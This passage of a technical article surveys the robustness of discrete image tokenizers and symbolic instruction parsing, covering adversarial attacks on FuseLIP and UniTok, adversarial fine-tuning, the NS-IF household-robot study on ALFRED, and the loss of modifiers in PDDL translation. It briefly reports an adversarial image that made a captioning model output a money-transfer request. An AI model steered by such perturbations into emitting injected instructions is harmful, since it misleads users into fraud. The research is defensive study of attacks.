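The main experiment tested FuseLIP, a model that matches images with text and receives images as TiTok codes, on four tasks. Two were image classification, on ten easy ImageNet classes and on the 101 object categories of Caltech101. The other two required finding the right picture from an example image and a text query. Average accuracy fell from 77.3% on clean images to 4.0% under the end-to-end attack at 2/255, and to 0.6% at 4/255.

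UniTok, a tokenizer trained on 1.28 billion pairs of images and texts, did no better. Its average accuracy on three classification tasks fell from 84.1% to 0.0% at both attack strengths. The score of a language model that used UniTok to answer questions about pictures fell from 66.9% to 10.0% at one strength and 6.4% at the other. In one captioning test, the attackers altered a picture of a pedestrian at a crossing so that the same model's caption was a request to transfer money to a bank account.

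Rounding also did almost nothing to keep the codes the same. At 4/255, the tokenizer attack changed an average of 126 of TiTok's 128 codes even when FuseLIP still answered correctly. Codes with different numbers can evidently carry similar information, so a changed code often does less harm than a switch from Tomato to Apple.

### What a more robust encoder recovers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders, which means that they continued the training of networks that already worked. For each training image, a ten-step attack looked for the perturbation that moved the vectors furthest. The training procedure then adjusted the encoder so that its vectors for the perturbed image came closer to the original encoder's vectors for the clean one. This took one pass through ImageNet and needed no labels. The codebook and the rest of each system stayed as they were. The averages for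 FuseLIP's four tasks show how much this recovered:

| Budget used in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| 4/255 | 74.6% | 52.1% | 27.0% |
| 8/255 | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| 12/255 | 68.1% | 55.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 63.5% | 52.6% | 40.6% |

Fine-tuning at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by about five points and raised accuracy at the smaller attack budget by 51 points. Larger fine-tuning budgets added little and lowered clean accuracy much more. The same fine-tuning at 8/255 raised UniTok's classification accuracy under attack from zero to 65.1% and 50.1%, and the question-answering model's to 47.1% and 39.4%.

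Training a whole classifier against attacks, including its encoder and codebook, worked better on the task it was trained for. Under attacks of size 2/255, its accuracy on the ten easy classes was 79.4%, compared with 64.4% after fine-tuning the encoder alone. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues put that encoder and codebook back into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on the two picture-finding tasks fell from about 70% to 31.8% and 15.2%.

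Evaluating the new encoders with only the tokenizer attack would have greatly overstated their robustness. On ImageNet, the tokenizer attack at 4/255 did not reduce the accuracy of UniTok fine-tuned at 8/255, while the end-to-end attack cut it from 58.3% to 23.6%.

Since only the encoder changed, the recovered accuracy must come from the encoder's training. The quantizer may still have helped, because the encoder only has to bring each vector close enough to its old position for the nearest codebook entry to stay the same. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not fine-tune a matching system without a quantizer, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the quantizer helped.

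## What happened when the idea was tested on household instructions?

In 2021, Shinoda and colleagues tested whether named symbols such as Tomato and Slice make a simulated household robot more robust, which experiments with unnamed codes can't show. An existing end-to-end model had often failed when objects looked unfamiliar or instructions were reworded, and the researchers attributed this to its sensitivity to small changes in images and text. They added object classes, predicates and arguments to that model, called the result the Neuro-Symbolic Instruction Follower (NS-IF), and compared it with the original.

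In the 2021 workshop version of the study, NS-IF received the correct predicate and argument for every instruction, even during testing. In the final version, which Shinoda and colleagues published at a multimedia conference in 2023, a parser inferred them from the text.

### The ALFRED benchmark

The study used a benchmark (a shared set of test problems) that Shridhar, Han and colleagues introduced in *ALFRED* (2019). It has 120 simulated rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. A planner with complete information about each room generated 8,055 demonstrations of tasks such as heating a slice of potato and putting it on the counter. The demonstrations average 50 actions. At least three paid annotators watched a video of each demonstration, and each wrote a goal for the whole task and an instruction for each subtask, such as walking to the knife or slicing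 the potato.

The robot sees only through its own camera. At each step it selects one of 13 actions: five move the robot or its camera, seven handle objects, and one ends the attempt. To handle an object, it must also draw a mask over that object's pixels in the current image. The simulator compares the mask with the true outlines of the objects to decide which one the robot has chosen, so a badly drawn mask can make the action fail even when the robot has picked the right action and object.

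Shinoda and colleagues tested on 820 sets of ALFRED instructions for rooms that also appear in the training data, and 821 for rooms that do not. They note that in both cases the objects the robot must select never appear in training, although other objects of the same classes do. ALFRED has 30 different apples, for example. The 821 sets cover only four rooms, so one difficult room could affect the results considerably.

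### How the end-to-end model failed

The end-to-end model, S2S+PM ("sequence-to-sequence with progress monitoring"), came with the benchmark as a simple baseline for other systems to beat. One network turns the camera picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the goal and instructions. A third network combines both with the previous action and outputs the next action. If the robot has to handle something, this network also outputs a mask that marks the object pixel by pixel, without naming it. Progress monitoring is an extra training exercise in which the network estimates how much of the task it has completed.

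S2S+PM completed 3.7% of whole tasks in familiar rooms and none in the four new ones. People who controlled the robot with a keyboard and mouse completed 91% of a sample of tasks in rooms that were also outside the training data. Shridhar and colleagues therefore also tested single subtasks. The simulator replays the expert's actions up to the start of a subtask, and then the model takes over. Shinoda and colleagues used only this test.

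When Shinoda and colleagues retrained S2S+PM, it succeeded in 37% of pickups in familiar rooms and 14% in new ones. For slicing, the rates were 20% and 3%. They concluded that the model copes badly with both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar rooms. The evidence is clearer for rooms, because the objects were new in both sets and their novelty alone can't explain the fall from 37% to 14%. The study gives no success rates for familiar objects, so it doesn't show how much the new colours and shapes lowered success.

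Changes in wording also caused failures. In the new rooms, S2S+PM completed 63 pickups with at least one annotator's wording, but 21 of these failed with another annotator's wording of the same instruction.

### How the Neuro-Symbolic Instruction Follower works

NS-IF keeps the baseline's picture network, language network and progress monitoring, and adds the Mask R-CNN detector, the RoBERTa parser, a subtask updater and an object selector. For *ALFWorld* (2020), Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues had already trained the detector on random pictures from ALFRED's training rooms. Shinoda and colleagues trained the parser themselves, using the correct predicates and arguments from ALFRED's PDDL files.

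The subtask updater is meant to identify which instruction the robot is carrying out. Shinoda and colleagues did not test it. They supplied the correct subtask during both training and testing because they wanted to evaluate each subtask separately.

The action decoder, a neural network, then chooses the next action using the predicate for the current subtask, the previous action, the numbers from the picture network and the annotator's original words. Shinoda and colleagues kept the words because a predicate and its argument leave out modifiers. Accuracy fell when they gave the language network only the symbols, though they don't report by how much.

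If the action involves an object, the object selector decides which one. Each class and each argument has a vector that the system learned in training. The selector multiplies the vector for an object's class by the vector for the argument, number by number, and adds the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an object = e^(its score) ÷ total of e^(score) over all detected objects

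For example, if the argument is Tomato and the scores are 4 for the tomato, 1 for the knife and 0 for the counter, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the selector returns the tomato's mask. If the subtask were uncertain, the selector would calculate these probabilities for every subtask and average them, giving more weight to the more likely subtasks. In the experiments, the system received the correct subtask, so the selector didn't need to average.

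Once the detector has output Tomato, the tomato's colour, shape and texture cannot affect the selector, as expected from the rounding argument. The selector therefore can't choose between a red tomato and a yellow one, because both have the same class and so the same score.

NS-IF's reasoning over symbols consists mainly of this matching step. It has no logic engine or planner, and a neural network still chooses the movements using continuous image features. NS-IF is therefore only a partial test of the idea that a program working on symbols will be robust.

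### Success on single subtasks

The final version also includes a stronger competitor, MOCA, which Singh, Bhambri and colleagues built for ALFRED and described in *Factorizing Perception and Policy for Interactive Instruction Following* (2020). MOCA uses separate networks for choosing actions and finding objects. In the success rates below, given in percent, Goto means walking to a place and Toggle means switching something, such as a lamp, on or off.

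| Rooms | Model | Goto | Pickup | Slice | Toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | S2S+PM | 55 | 37 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | MOCA | 67 | 64 | 67 | 95 |
| Familiar | NS-IF | 43 | 64 | 71 | 83 |
| Familiar | NS-IF with correct labels | 43 | 69 | 73 | 100 |
| New | S2S+PM | 26 | 14 | 3 | 34 |
| New | MOCA | 50 | 60 | 68 | 11 |
| New | NS-IF | 32 | 60 | 77 | 43 |
| New | NS-IF with correct labels | 32 | 65 | 78 | 49 |

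In new rooms, NS-IF beat S2S+PM by 46 percentage points on Pickup, 74 on Slice and 9 on Toggle. In the workshop version, the gains were 52, 73 and 18 points. Having to parse the instructions thus halved the gain on Toggle but barely changed the gain on Slice. This fits the parser's accuracy in new rooms, where it identified the right argument for 96% of Slice instructions but only 65% of Toggle instructions.

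In familiar rooms, NS-IF did worse than S2S+PM on Toggle. NS-IF succeeded every time when it was given correct labels, so its failures all came from the parser's mistakes. S2S+PM was trained end to end and had no separate parsing step that could fail.

Correct labels made no difference on Goto, even though the parser chose the wrong argument for more than a quarter of those instructions. Shinoda and colleagues infer that NS-IF did not fully use the argument when walking. They suggest that it may need to predict a top-down view of the room or work out its destination from the visible objects.

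NS-IF's large gains are partly due to a weak baseline, a retrained version of S2S+PM. Shridhar and colleagues had reported better results for their own version, on a score that also penalises detours. In new rooms, their version scored 21 on Pickup and 12 on Slice, the retrained version scored 11 and 3, and NS-IF scored 49 and 66. NS-IF's lead over their version is still large, at 28 points on Pickup and 54 on Slice, compared with 38 and 63 over the retrained version.

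The choice of subtasks also favoured NS-IF. ALFRED has eight kinds of subtask, and the comparison used the four on which the original S2S+PM scored lowest in new rooms. S2S+PM had scored 92 on cooling objects and 89 on heating them, partly because microwaves look much the same in every kitchen. Shinoda and colleagues say that NS-IF did not improve results on subtasks that require a location, such as putting objects down, because the detector had not been trained to recognise locations.

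### Did rewording the instruction matter less?

The comparison between objects was not a controlled one, since nobody changed an apple's colour and left the rest of the scene alone. The test of wording came closer to that, because only the annotator changed. The table gives the number of Pickup cases in new rooms that succeeded with all the wordings, some of them or none:

| Model | All | Some | None | "Some" as a share of cases with any success |
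|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2S+PM | 42 | 21 | 281 | 33% |
| MOCA | 155 | 84 | 103 | 35% |
| NS-IF | 182 | 36 | 122 | 17% |
| NS-IF with correct labels | 218 | 12 | 113 | 5% |

S2S+PM had the fewest mixed results of the three models that had to interpret the text themselves, but only because it failed so often with every wording. The last column, calculated from the counts, therefore leaves out the cases where a model always failed. By that measure, rewording affected NS-IF about half as often as it affected the other two.

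The workshop version found mixed results in fewer than 4% of Pickup cases and in none for Slice or Toggle, and it concluded that NS-IF was robust to paraphrases. But NS-IF was given the correct predicate and argument, so it received the same symbols for every wording. The few mixed results probably arose because the annotator's words also reached the action decoder directly. The final version reports the same counts for NS-IF with correct labels, although the success rates differ by a few points, so the counts may come from the earlier run.

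Using the parser raised the number of mixed Pickup results in new rooms from 12 to 36. On Toggle in familiar rooms, S2S+PM succeeded with every wording in all 29 cases, while NS-IF did so in only 17 and had mixed results in the other 12. When given correct labels, NS-IF also succeeded with every wording in all 29. A parser that labels two paraphrases differently can therefore make a robot more sensitive to wording than a model without symbols. NS-IF was also no more consistent than S2S+PM on Goto in new rooms, where 46% of its cases with any success were mixed, compared with 40% for S2S+PM.

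NS-IF's better consistency on Pickup may also be partly due to RoBERTa's earlier training on general text, since the language network in S2S+PM was trained only on ALFRED. Shinoda and colleagues did not test an end-to-end model with RoBERTa as its language network, which would have shown how much the symbols added.

Even much larger language models are still sensitive to small input changes. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instructions lowered the success of two language-model agents on household tasks from 80.7% to 63.8% and from 82.1% to 60.1%.

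### What produced the gains on Pickup and Slice?

Unlike S2S+PM, NS-IF has symbols, a separately trained detector, extra training labels, a pretrained language model and the correct subtask. Shinoda and colleagues did not remove these one at a time. The only variants of NS-IF they compared were ones in which they replaced the parser's output with correct labels or gave the language network only symbols.

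Shinoda and colleagues call MOCA an end-to-end model, but it also uses a discrete symbol. One network picks the target object's class, such as Tomato, and a pretrained Mask R-CNN supplies a mask for that class. Unlike NS-IF, MOCA has no language parser and doesn't receive the correct subtask, yet it matched NS-IF on Pickup in both familiar and new rooms. The parser and the correct subtask therefore don't seem necessary for most of the gain over S2S+PM. The gain more likely comes from combining an explicit object class with a pretrained detector, which both systems do.

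Singh and colleagues removed both the class label and the ready-made masks from a version of MOCA, which then had to draw masks in the same way as S2S+PM. Whole-task success fell from 15.85% to 3.90% in familiar rooms and from 2.92% to 0.50% in new ones. Because both were removed together, their effects can't be separated. Losing the masks could by itself explain much of the drop, since the simulator needs a good outline to identify the object. The detector had also been trained on labelled pictures in which it had to find many objects, whereas S2S+PM was trained to draw masks only for objects that the expert handled.

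A fairer test of discreteness would give an end-to-end model the same masks and let it choose among them using continuous image features, without class labels. Mao and colleagues ran a similar control for image codes, but neither Singh and colleagues nor Shinoda and colleagues report one for household robots.

In new rooms, NS-IF scored 77% on slicing and MOCA scored 68%, but this is weak evidence for the parser because there were only about 31 slicing cases, each with roughly three wordings. NS-IF had a larger advantage on Toggle in new rooms, 43% against 11%, but there were only about 53 cases, and S2S+PM reached 34% without symbols.

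The effect of supplying the correct subtask is harder to judge. In *Are you doing what I say?*, Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021) measured how often S2S+PM gave the most weight to a word from the instruction it should have been following. It did so 58.9% of the time in familiar rooms, about twice the 29.4% expected by chance. In new rooms it did so 35.4% of the time, barely above the 32.8% expected by chance. The experimenters gave NS-IF the current instruction, so it didn't have to identify the instruction itself.

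A robot that knows the current instruction does not always succeed, however. In *Are We There Yet?*, Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021) gave a version of the baseline one instruction at a time on a single type of task. In new rooms, its score for predicting the expert's next action rose from 75.6 to 85.3, but it walked to the right place 26.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% before. They give no separate results for picking up or slicing. When Chiang and colleagues gave MOCA a perfect pointer to the current instruction, it completed 0.5% of whole tasks in new rooms, compared with 3.8% for the published MOCA, although they had trained their version for less time. They suggest that a robot may also need information from neighbouring instructions.

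### From subtasks to whole tasks

Shinoda and colleagues did not measure how many whole tasks NS-IF can complete. They left that for future work because the measurement requires a subtask updater that works without being given the correct answer.

ALFRED tasks contain 7.5 subtasks on average, and the robot must usually walk somewhere before it can handle an object. Moving a watch from the television stand to the coffee table, for example, takes two Goto subtasks. NS-IF completed 32% of Goto subtasks in new rooms, so if the two were independent, it would complete both about 10% of the time, before counting any failures to pick up the watch or put it down. MOCA was better at walking and equally good at picking things up, yet it completed only 5.36% of whole tasks in new rooms. In a full task, the robot's earlier mistakes also affect later subtasks, whereas the subtask test always starts from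 the expert's position.

Shinoda and colleagues traced the remaining Pickup and Slice failures to the robot choosing the wrong next action or failing to find objects after opening a drawer or fridge. A more stable symbol for a visible tomato would solve neither problem. They also saw signs that NS-IF is relatively robust to new rooms, and suggested that its detector is less affected by scenery than the baseline's image network. NS-IF's stable success rates on Pickup and Slice support this claim of robustness, but MOCA's were just as stable. On Toggle, NS-IF's success rate fell from 83% to 43%. Even with correct labels, it failed with every wording in 25 of 53 cases in new rooms, so parsing errors can't explain most of the fall.

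Shinoda and colleagues did not search for the pixel changes or phrases most likely to make the detector or parser fail, as an attacker would. The unfamiliar objects came from the simulator, and the different wordings came from annotators who were trying to be clear. The tests also did not include blur, noise or changed lighting.

In the workshop version, Shinoda and colleagues also warn that the test set contains no unknown classes of object. A new kind of apple still belongs to a class the detector has learned, but a fruit missing from its list would have no correct symbol. Extending the method to other tasks could take a lot of work, because people would have to add the correct predicates, arguments and subtasks to most other datasets, whereas ALFRED already contains them. The simulator supplies the detector's training labels automatically, and Shinoda and colleagues leave open how well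 a detector trained on simulated pictures would work in a real kitchen.

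## What is lost when an instruction becomes a predicate and its arguments?

A parser that gives paraphrases the same symbols can also do so for requests that mean different things. If its output format has no place for modifiers, it returns Slice(Tomato) for both "slice the tomato" and "slice the red tomato", and a robot asked to slice the red tomato may slice a green one.

The table compares two parsers on four requests, in a kitchen with several tomatoes of different colours.

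| Request | Same meaning as "slice the tomato"? | Parser with no place for modifiers | Parser with places for modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut up the tomato | Yes | Slice(Tomato) | Slice(Tomato) |
| Slice the red tomato | No | Slice(Tomato) | Slice(Tomato, colour: red) |
| Slice the tomato thinly | No | Slice(Tomato) | Slice(Tomato, thickness: thin) |
| Slice two tomatoes | No | Slice(Tomato) | Slice(Tomato, number: 2) |

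Two error rates separate useful merging from harmful merging:

paraphrase error = share of rewordings with the same meaning that change the output

missed-change error = share of requests with a different meaning that leave the output unchanged

The parser with no place for modifiers has a paraphrase error of 0% (0 of 1) and a missed-change error of 100% (3 of 3). A program that gave every sentence its own symbol would have a paraphrase error of 100% and a missed-change error of 0%. Jones and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with typos. Giving "at" and "aunt" the same code increased stability but reduced fidelity.

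A test that measures only the paraphrase error would give a perfect score to a program that answered Slice(Tomato) to "wash the lettuce" and every paraphrase of it. The household-robot study avoided this by giving credit for a wording only if the robot then did the right thing. But Shinoda and colleagues treated modifiers as words annotators could drop without changing the intent, so we can learn little from their test about modifiers that do change it.

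Whether a modifier matters can also depend on the scene. If the only tomato on the counter is red, "slice the tomato" and "slice the red tomato" require the same action. A parser that processes only the sentence has no information about the counter, so the safer design keeps the word "red" until the robot has scanned the counter.

### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Image classifiers can have the same fault, called excessive invariance, in which the output stays the same although the correct label has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated it in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a network that can run backwards, from its output to an image. The network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers but uses only 1,000 of them, one for each class, to choose a label. The researchers combined the 1,000 class numbers from one photograph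 with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The new images looked mostly like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The researchers also searched for such images for an ordinary network, which cannot run backwards, and found them.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class but not for using all the relevant evidence. A parser trained only on labels such as Slice and Tomato probably has the same fault, since its training doesn't reward it for keeping "red".

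Training a classifier to resist small changes can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues explain why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its correct label. The designer chooses a radius ε and requires the classifier to give the picture the same label after any change up to that size.

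- If ε is larger than ε*, the classifier has to give the old label to at least one picture that now shows something else.
- If ε is smaller than ε*, the requirement does not cover pictures that lie farther away but still show the same thing, so the classifier may get those wrong.

The argument assumes that the distance measure does not match the labels. A matching measure would place every picture of a 3 closer to a given 3 than any picture of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example. Their result means that no radius can rule out both errors when the measure does not match, although a perfect classifier would make neither.

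The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much an instruction's meaning has changed. Changing "slice the tomato" to "slice the red tomato" takes one edit, while changing it to "cut up the tomato" takes two, one to replace "slice" and one to add "up". A parser required to ignore every one-word edit would have to ignore "red", but could still treat "cut up" differently from "slice".

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on handwritten digits. They used a classifier mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered images so that people would read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand. It gave wrong answers because it kept the original label, as guaranteed,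 for images that now showed another digit.

A limit of 0.4 is very large, about 100 of the 255 brightness steps. With a limit of 0.3, even the changes made by hand altered people's reading of only 26% of the digits, compared with 88% at 0.4. But even models trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended models, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports the same pattern. Sentences allow even less change before their meaning shifts, because a single word such as "not" can reverse an instruction.

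### Five kinds of loss

Some modifiers specify which object is meant. One ALFRED instruction sends the robot to "the counter beside the microwave", but the symbols for this step are just Goto and countertop. In a kitchen with two counters, these symbols fit both. The robot can recover the missing information only if another part of the system keeps the instruction's original words.

Manner is harder to recover. A planner's goal normally describes how the world should be at the end, and isSliced(Tomato_0) is true whether the slices are thick or thin. The word "gently" may make no difference to the final state, since a cup on a shelf looks the same whether the robot set it down softly or dropped it from a centimetre above.

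Predicates can sometimes express quantity easily. For "slice two tomatoes", the goal can contain isSliced(Tomato_0) and isSliced(Tomato_1). But "stir the soup twice" describes a repeated action, and the soup's symbolic state is the same after one stir as after two unless the domain includes a counter.

A goal that describes only the final state also omits the order of the steps. "Wash the tomato, then slice it" becomes isClean(Tomato_0) and isSliced(Tomato_0), and a planner can satisfy both by slicing the tomato before washing it.

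Losing a negation does the most damage. When "Don't slice the tomato" becomes Slice(Tomato), the robot does exactly what the user ruled out. A prohibition can also cover the whole route. Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that reaching a sofa while avoiding part of the room is a different requirement from just ending up at the sofa.

Merging words does no harm if another symbol preserves the difference between them. *Semantic Task Planning for Service Robots in Open World* (Cui, Shuai and Chen, 2020) describes a robot that uses one action for "give", "bring" and "take", which all move an object from one place to another. The robot preserves the direction by storing the starting place and the destination separately.

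### Davidson's analysis of adverbs

Logic can represent most modifiers. The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1967 essay, *The Logical Form of Action Sentences*, shows how to include many of them. Suppose instead that Slice has only two places, one for the person and one for the thing. "Ana sliced the tomato in the kitchen with a knife" would need a different predicate with four places, and each new combination of phrases would need another. The logic would also have no general way to infer from the longer sentence that Ana sliced the tomato.

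Davidson's solution was to give the verb one extra place, for the event itself. Each added phrase then becomes a separate statement about that event:

there is an event e such that Slice(Ana, Tomato_0, e) and In(e, Kitchen) and With(e, Knife_0)

Slice stays the same however many phrases follow. The inference also becomes simple, because if all the statements joined by "and" are true, the first is true by itself. The same notation can cover repetition and order. "Stir twice" becomes two events, and "wash, then slice" includes a statement that one event comes before another.

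Manner is harder to represent. Davidson set aside adverbs such as "slowly" because they depend on how we describe the event, though many later linguists represented manner with predicates such as Slow(e). If someone swims across the English Channel in fifteen hours, the same event is fast for a swim but slow for a crossing. A robot has the same difficulty with "gently", which calls for much less force with an egg than with a jar lid.

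The parser that Shinoda and colleagues built has no way to represent such statements. Adding a notation for them would solve only part of the problem. Someone must still decide which modifiers the vocabulary includes, the parser must recognise them in the sentence, and the robot must connect each one to something it can detect or do.

### Details that translators leave out

Even when a formal language can express a detail, a translator may omit it. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had four language models translate descriptions of everyday tasks with 5 to 100 steps, some of which could run at the same time. One target was PDDL 2.1, a version of PDDL with durations. The other was the input format of the scheduling program CP-SAT, where the model simply lists the steps, their durations and pairs such as "step 2 before step 4".

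The PDDL prompt required the models to include every step's completion in the goal, so that the planner could not skip any. Even so, 99.5% of the PDDL translations had incomplete goals, compared with none of the CP-SAT translations. At least one required ordering was missing from 94.1% of the PDDL translations and 1.3% of the CP-SAT ones.

The 99.5% figure may overstate how often a planner could skip a step. The incomplete goal that Zhang and colleagues print, for a chocolate cake, includes the predicate step_done for all five steps. It lacks a second set of markers, s1_done to s4_done, but a planner might still have to carry out every step. The missing orderings are stronger evidence of lost meaning, and they help explain why 45% of the PDDL translations gave the right total time but only 5% gave a fully correct plan.

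Most of this loss occurred when the models wrote PDDL, not when they read the task. In a separate test, the models wrote a plain list of steps, durations and orderings, which an ordinary program converted to PDDL, and the share of correct plans rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. Expressing a single "before" in PDDL requires a predicate that appears consistently in the effects of one action and the conditions of another. The models often left out one of these parts.

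Other requests cannot be expressed in the available symbols. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals, mostly for testing video games. More than half came from colleagues who had no experience with PDDL and could not see the symbols. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the symbols supplied, among them "jump ten times", "perform 3 headshots in a row" and a request to harvest 10,000 resources within 20 minutes.

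Goals are often inexpressible here because nobody had defined the right symbol. "Go through a portal" would be an ordinary goal if the domain contained portals, and a counter would track the ten jumps. A few goals cannot be expressed in classical planning at all, such as requiring a rifleman to win half of all shootouts against another rifleman.

An instruction can lose a modifier when it is translated into a formal goal. For example, Balyo and colleagues list the player goal "collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as translatable. The models had to return only a goal clause, which can state the amount but not the speed, because PDDL puts quantities to minimise, such as time, in a separate part of the problem. A translation could therefore count as correct even if it omitted "as fast as possible".

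### Slots, chained descriptions and learned manner

The simplest remedy is to add a slot for each kind of modifier. Cui and colleagues' robot uses a grammar program to find adjectives, numbers, negations and possessives attached to nouns. "Two apples" becomes number(apple, 2), and for "give Mary two apples" the planner receives the goal that exactly two apples are with Mary. The slots belong to objects, so there is no slot for "gently", which describes an action.

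Cui and colleagues report five demonstrations in a simulated house and no accuracy figures. None of the five requests contained a colour, a size or a number above one, so they provide little evidence that the slots work. In one demonstration, the parser kept a modifier that the robot later dropped. The user asked for a cup from the living-room table, but the robot found that table empty and fetched a cup from the kitchen. This is helpful if the user wanted any cup, but wrong if they wanted the particular cup they had asked for.

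Quartey's LIMP system keeps longer descriptions. A language model translates the instruction into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic so that it can express order and avoidance. Each object in the formula can carry a chain of spatial relations. "The yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove" becomes a yellow_cabinet above a fridge, which is next to a stove. Image networks find all the candidates in pictures the robot has already taken, and a program removes any that don't satisfy the relations. The colour stays in the object's name, so the image networks have to interpret it.

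A further program turns the formula into a diagram of the stages the robot must pass through. At each stage, the planner marks the places to reach and the places to avoid on a map and treats the latter as obstacles. Quartey compared LIMP with two other systems on 150 instructions for five real environments. In one, a language model listed the subgoals in order, and in the other it wrote a program for the robot. The table gives the share of instructions for which each system produced a plan that met all the requirements:

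| Kind of instruction | LIMP | List of subgoals | Written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple wording | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed object descriptions | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex order | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Complex order and spatial descriptions | 79% | 38% | 38% |
| Implied wishes | 76% | 96% | 68% |

Quartey gave both competitors LIMP's chained descriptions and spatial reasoning, so LIMP's large lead on complex instructions probably comes from its treatment of order and avoidance. LIMP also made fewer mistakes in identifying what to avoid, with an average error rate of 0.04, compared with 0.12 and 0.24 for the competitors.

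LIMP did worse than the list of subgoals when instructions only implied what the user wanted, as when someone who likes fruit asks it to put something they would like on the sofa. Such an instruction names no object to put in the formula, and Quartey says the translation step was not designed for these cases. LIMP also determines "in front of" from one fixed point on the map, so the answer can be wrong for a user standing on the other side of the room. Its only predicates for actions are near, pick and release, so a formula can't specify how an action should be done.

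In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023), an agent learns rules about how to perform actions. One such rule is red(s) ∧ square(s) → gently(a), which means that if the object in situation s is a red square, the agent should perform action a gently. The adverb is a predicate of the action, much as in the event notation. Its meaning is a range of values on a scale, which is energy for "gently" and speed for "slowly". The agent learns the range from a teacher who says "yes" or gives corrections such as "no, do it quickly".

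The experiment replaced real movements with curves on a screen and real objects with coloured shapes. Across 100 objects, the teacher corrected the agent 5 times on average, compared with 10 times for an agent that learned only from "yes" and "no". When the teacher left out the reason for half of the rules, the averages rose to 11 and 16. The designers had told the agent which scale each adverb belonged to. Each adverb had one range for all objects, so this version of the agent could not learn that "gently" means less force for an egg than for a jar lid.

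A system can also pass the original words to the later network along with the symbols, as Shinoda and colleagues did. This keeps every modifier, but any change in wording then changes the network's input.

### When is an extra slot worth having?

Each new slot is another value that the parser can get wrong. Suppose that it gets the predicate and argument right with probability b, and that a modifier matters in a share p of all requests. A parser without slots is then fully right with probability b × (1 − p). If a parser with slots fills them correctly with probability r, which includes leaving them empty when it should, its probability of being fully right is b × r. This assumes that the errors are independent. The slots improve overall accuracy only if

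r > 1 − p

With b = 0.9 and r = 0.9, slots raise accuracy from 72% to 81% if modifiers matter in 20% of requests. If modifiers matter in only 5%, slots lower accuracy from 85.5% to 81%. A benchmark in which modifiers seldom matter can make a parser that ignores them look like the better design. The calculation also weights all errors equally, although ignoring "don't" is usually worse than slicing a tomato too thickly.

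Slots can also make a parser somewhat sensitive to wording again. It might fill the thickness slot for "slice it thinly" and "cut it into thin slices" but leave it empty for "slice it finely". The three requests would then lead to two different actions, whereas a parser without slots would treat them alike.

### Refusing, asking and checking

A system can also decline a request that its symbols cannot express. With Balyo and colleagues' early prompts, models often invented a goal for such requests. The researchers then added a list of possible reasons for refusing, such as a missing predicate or an ambiguous request. With the final prompt, six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the 90 requests correctly. Each model still produced a goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests, and some refused up to three requests they could have translated. The researchers counted any refusal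 of an inexpressible request as correct without checking the model's explanation, so some of these refusals may have been made for the wrong reason.

By asking the user, a system can complete a request it would otherwise refuse. Cui and colleagues' robot asks when it cannot identify the object or place in a command. LIMP shows the user its object descriptions and an English version of the planned stages, and the user can correct them before the robot moves. Quartey's success rates above do not include such corrections. Each check takes the user time, and asking helps only if the system can detect that something is unclear. For example, a parser that cannot represent "red" may output Slice(Tomato) without detecting any ambiguity.

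Automatic checks are quicker but can miss lost meaning. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a translation only if the file was valid PDDL and fit the domain, a planner found a plan that a separate program confirmed, and a language model judged the translation faithful to the description. On PDDL 2.1 tasks, 50% of all translations passed all these tests but did not match the reference file. With a worked example in the prompt, the figure was 67%.

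Two different files can describe the same task, so a translation that doesn't match the reference may still be correct. Rosa and colleagues therefore compared 24 translations with the original descriptions by hand. The language model had accepted 12 of them, including 3 that changed the task, and rejected the other 12, including 8 that were faithful.

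## Do later robots that plan with symbols cope better with changed scenes and wording?

The first household test compared a partly symbolic robot with a weak end-to-end model, without changing the lighting or the camera. Newer benchmarks change both, and researchers have used them to test much stronger end-to-end models.

### How far do end-to-end robots fall?

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered versions of these tasks. Each version changes one thing: the camera, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise, the arrangement of the objects, the robot's starting position or the wording of the instruction.

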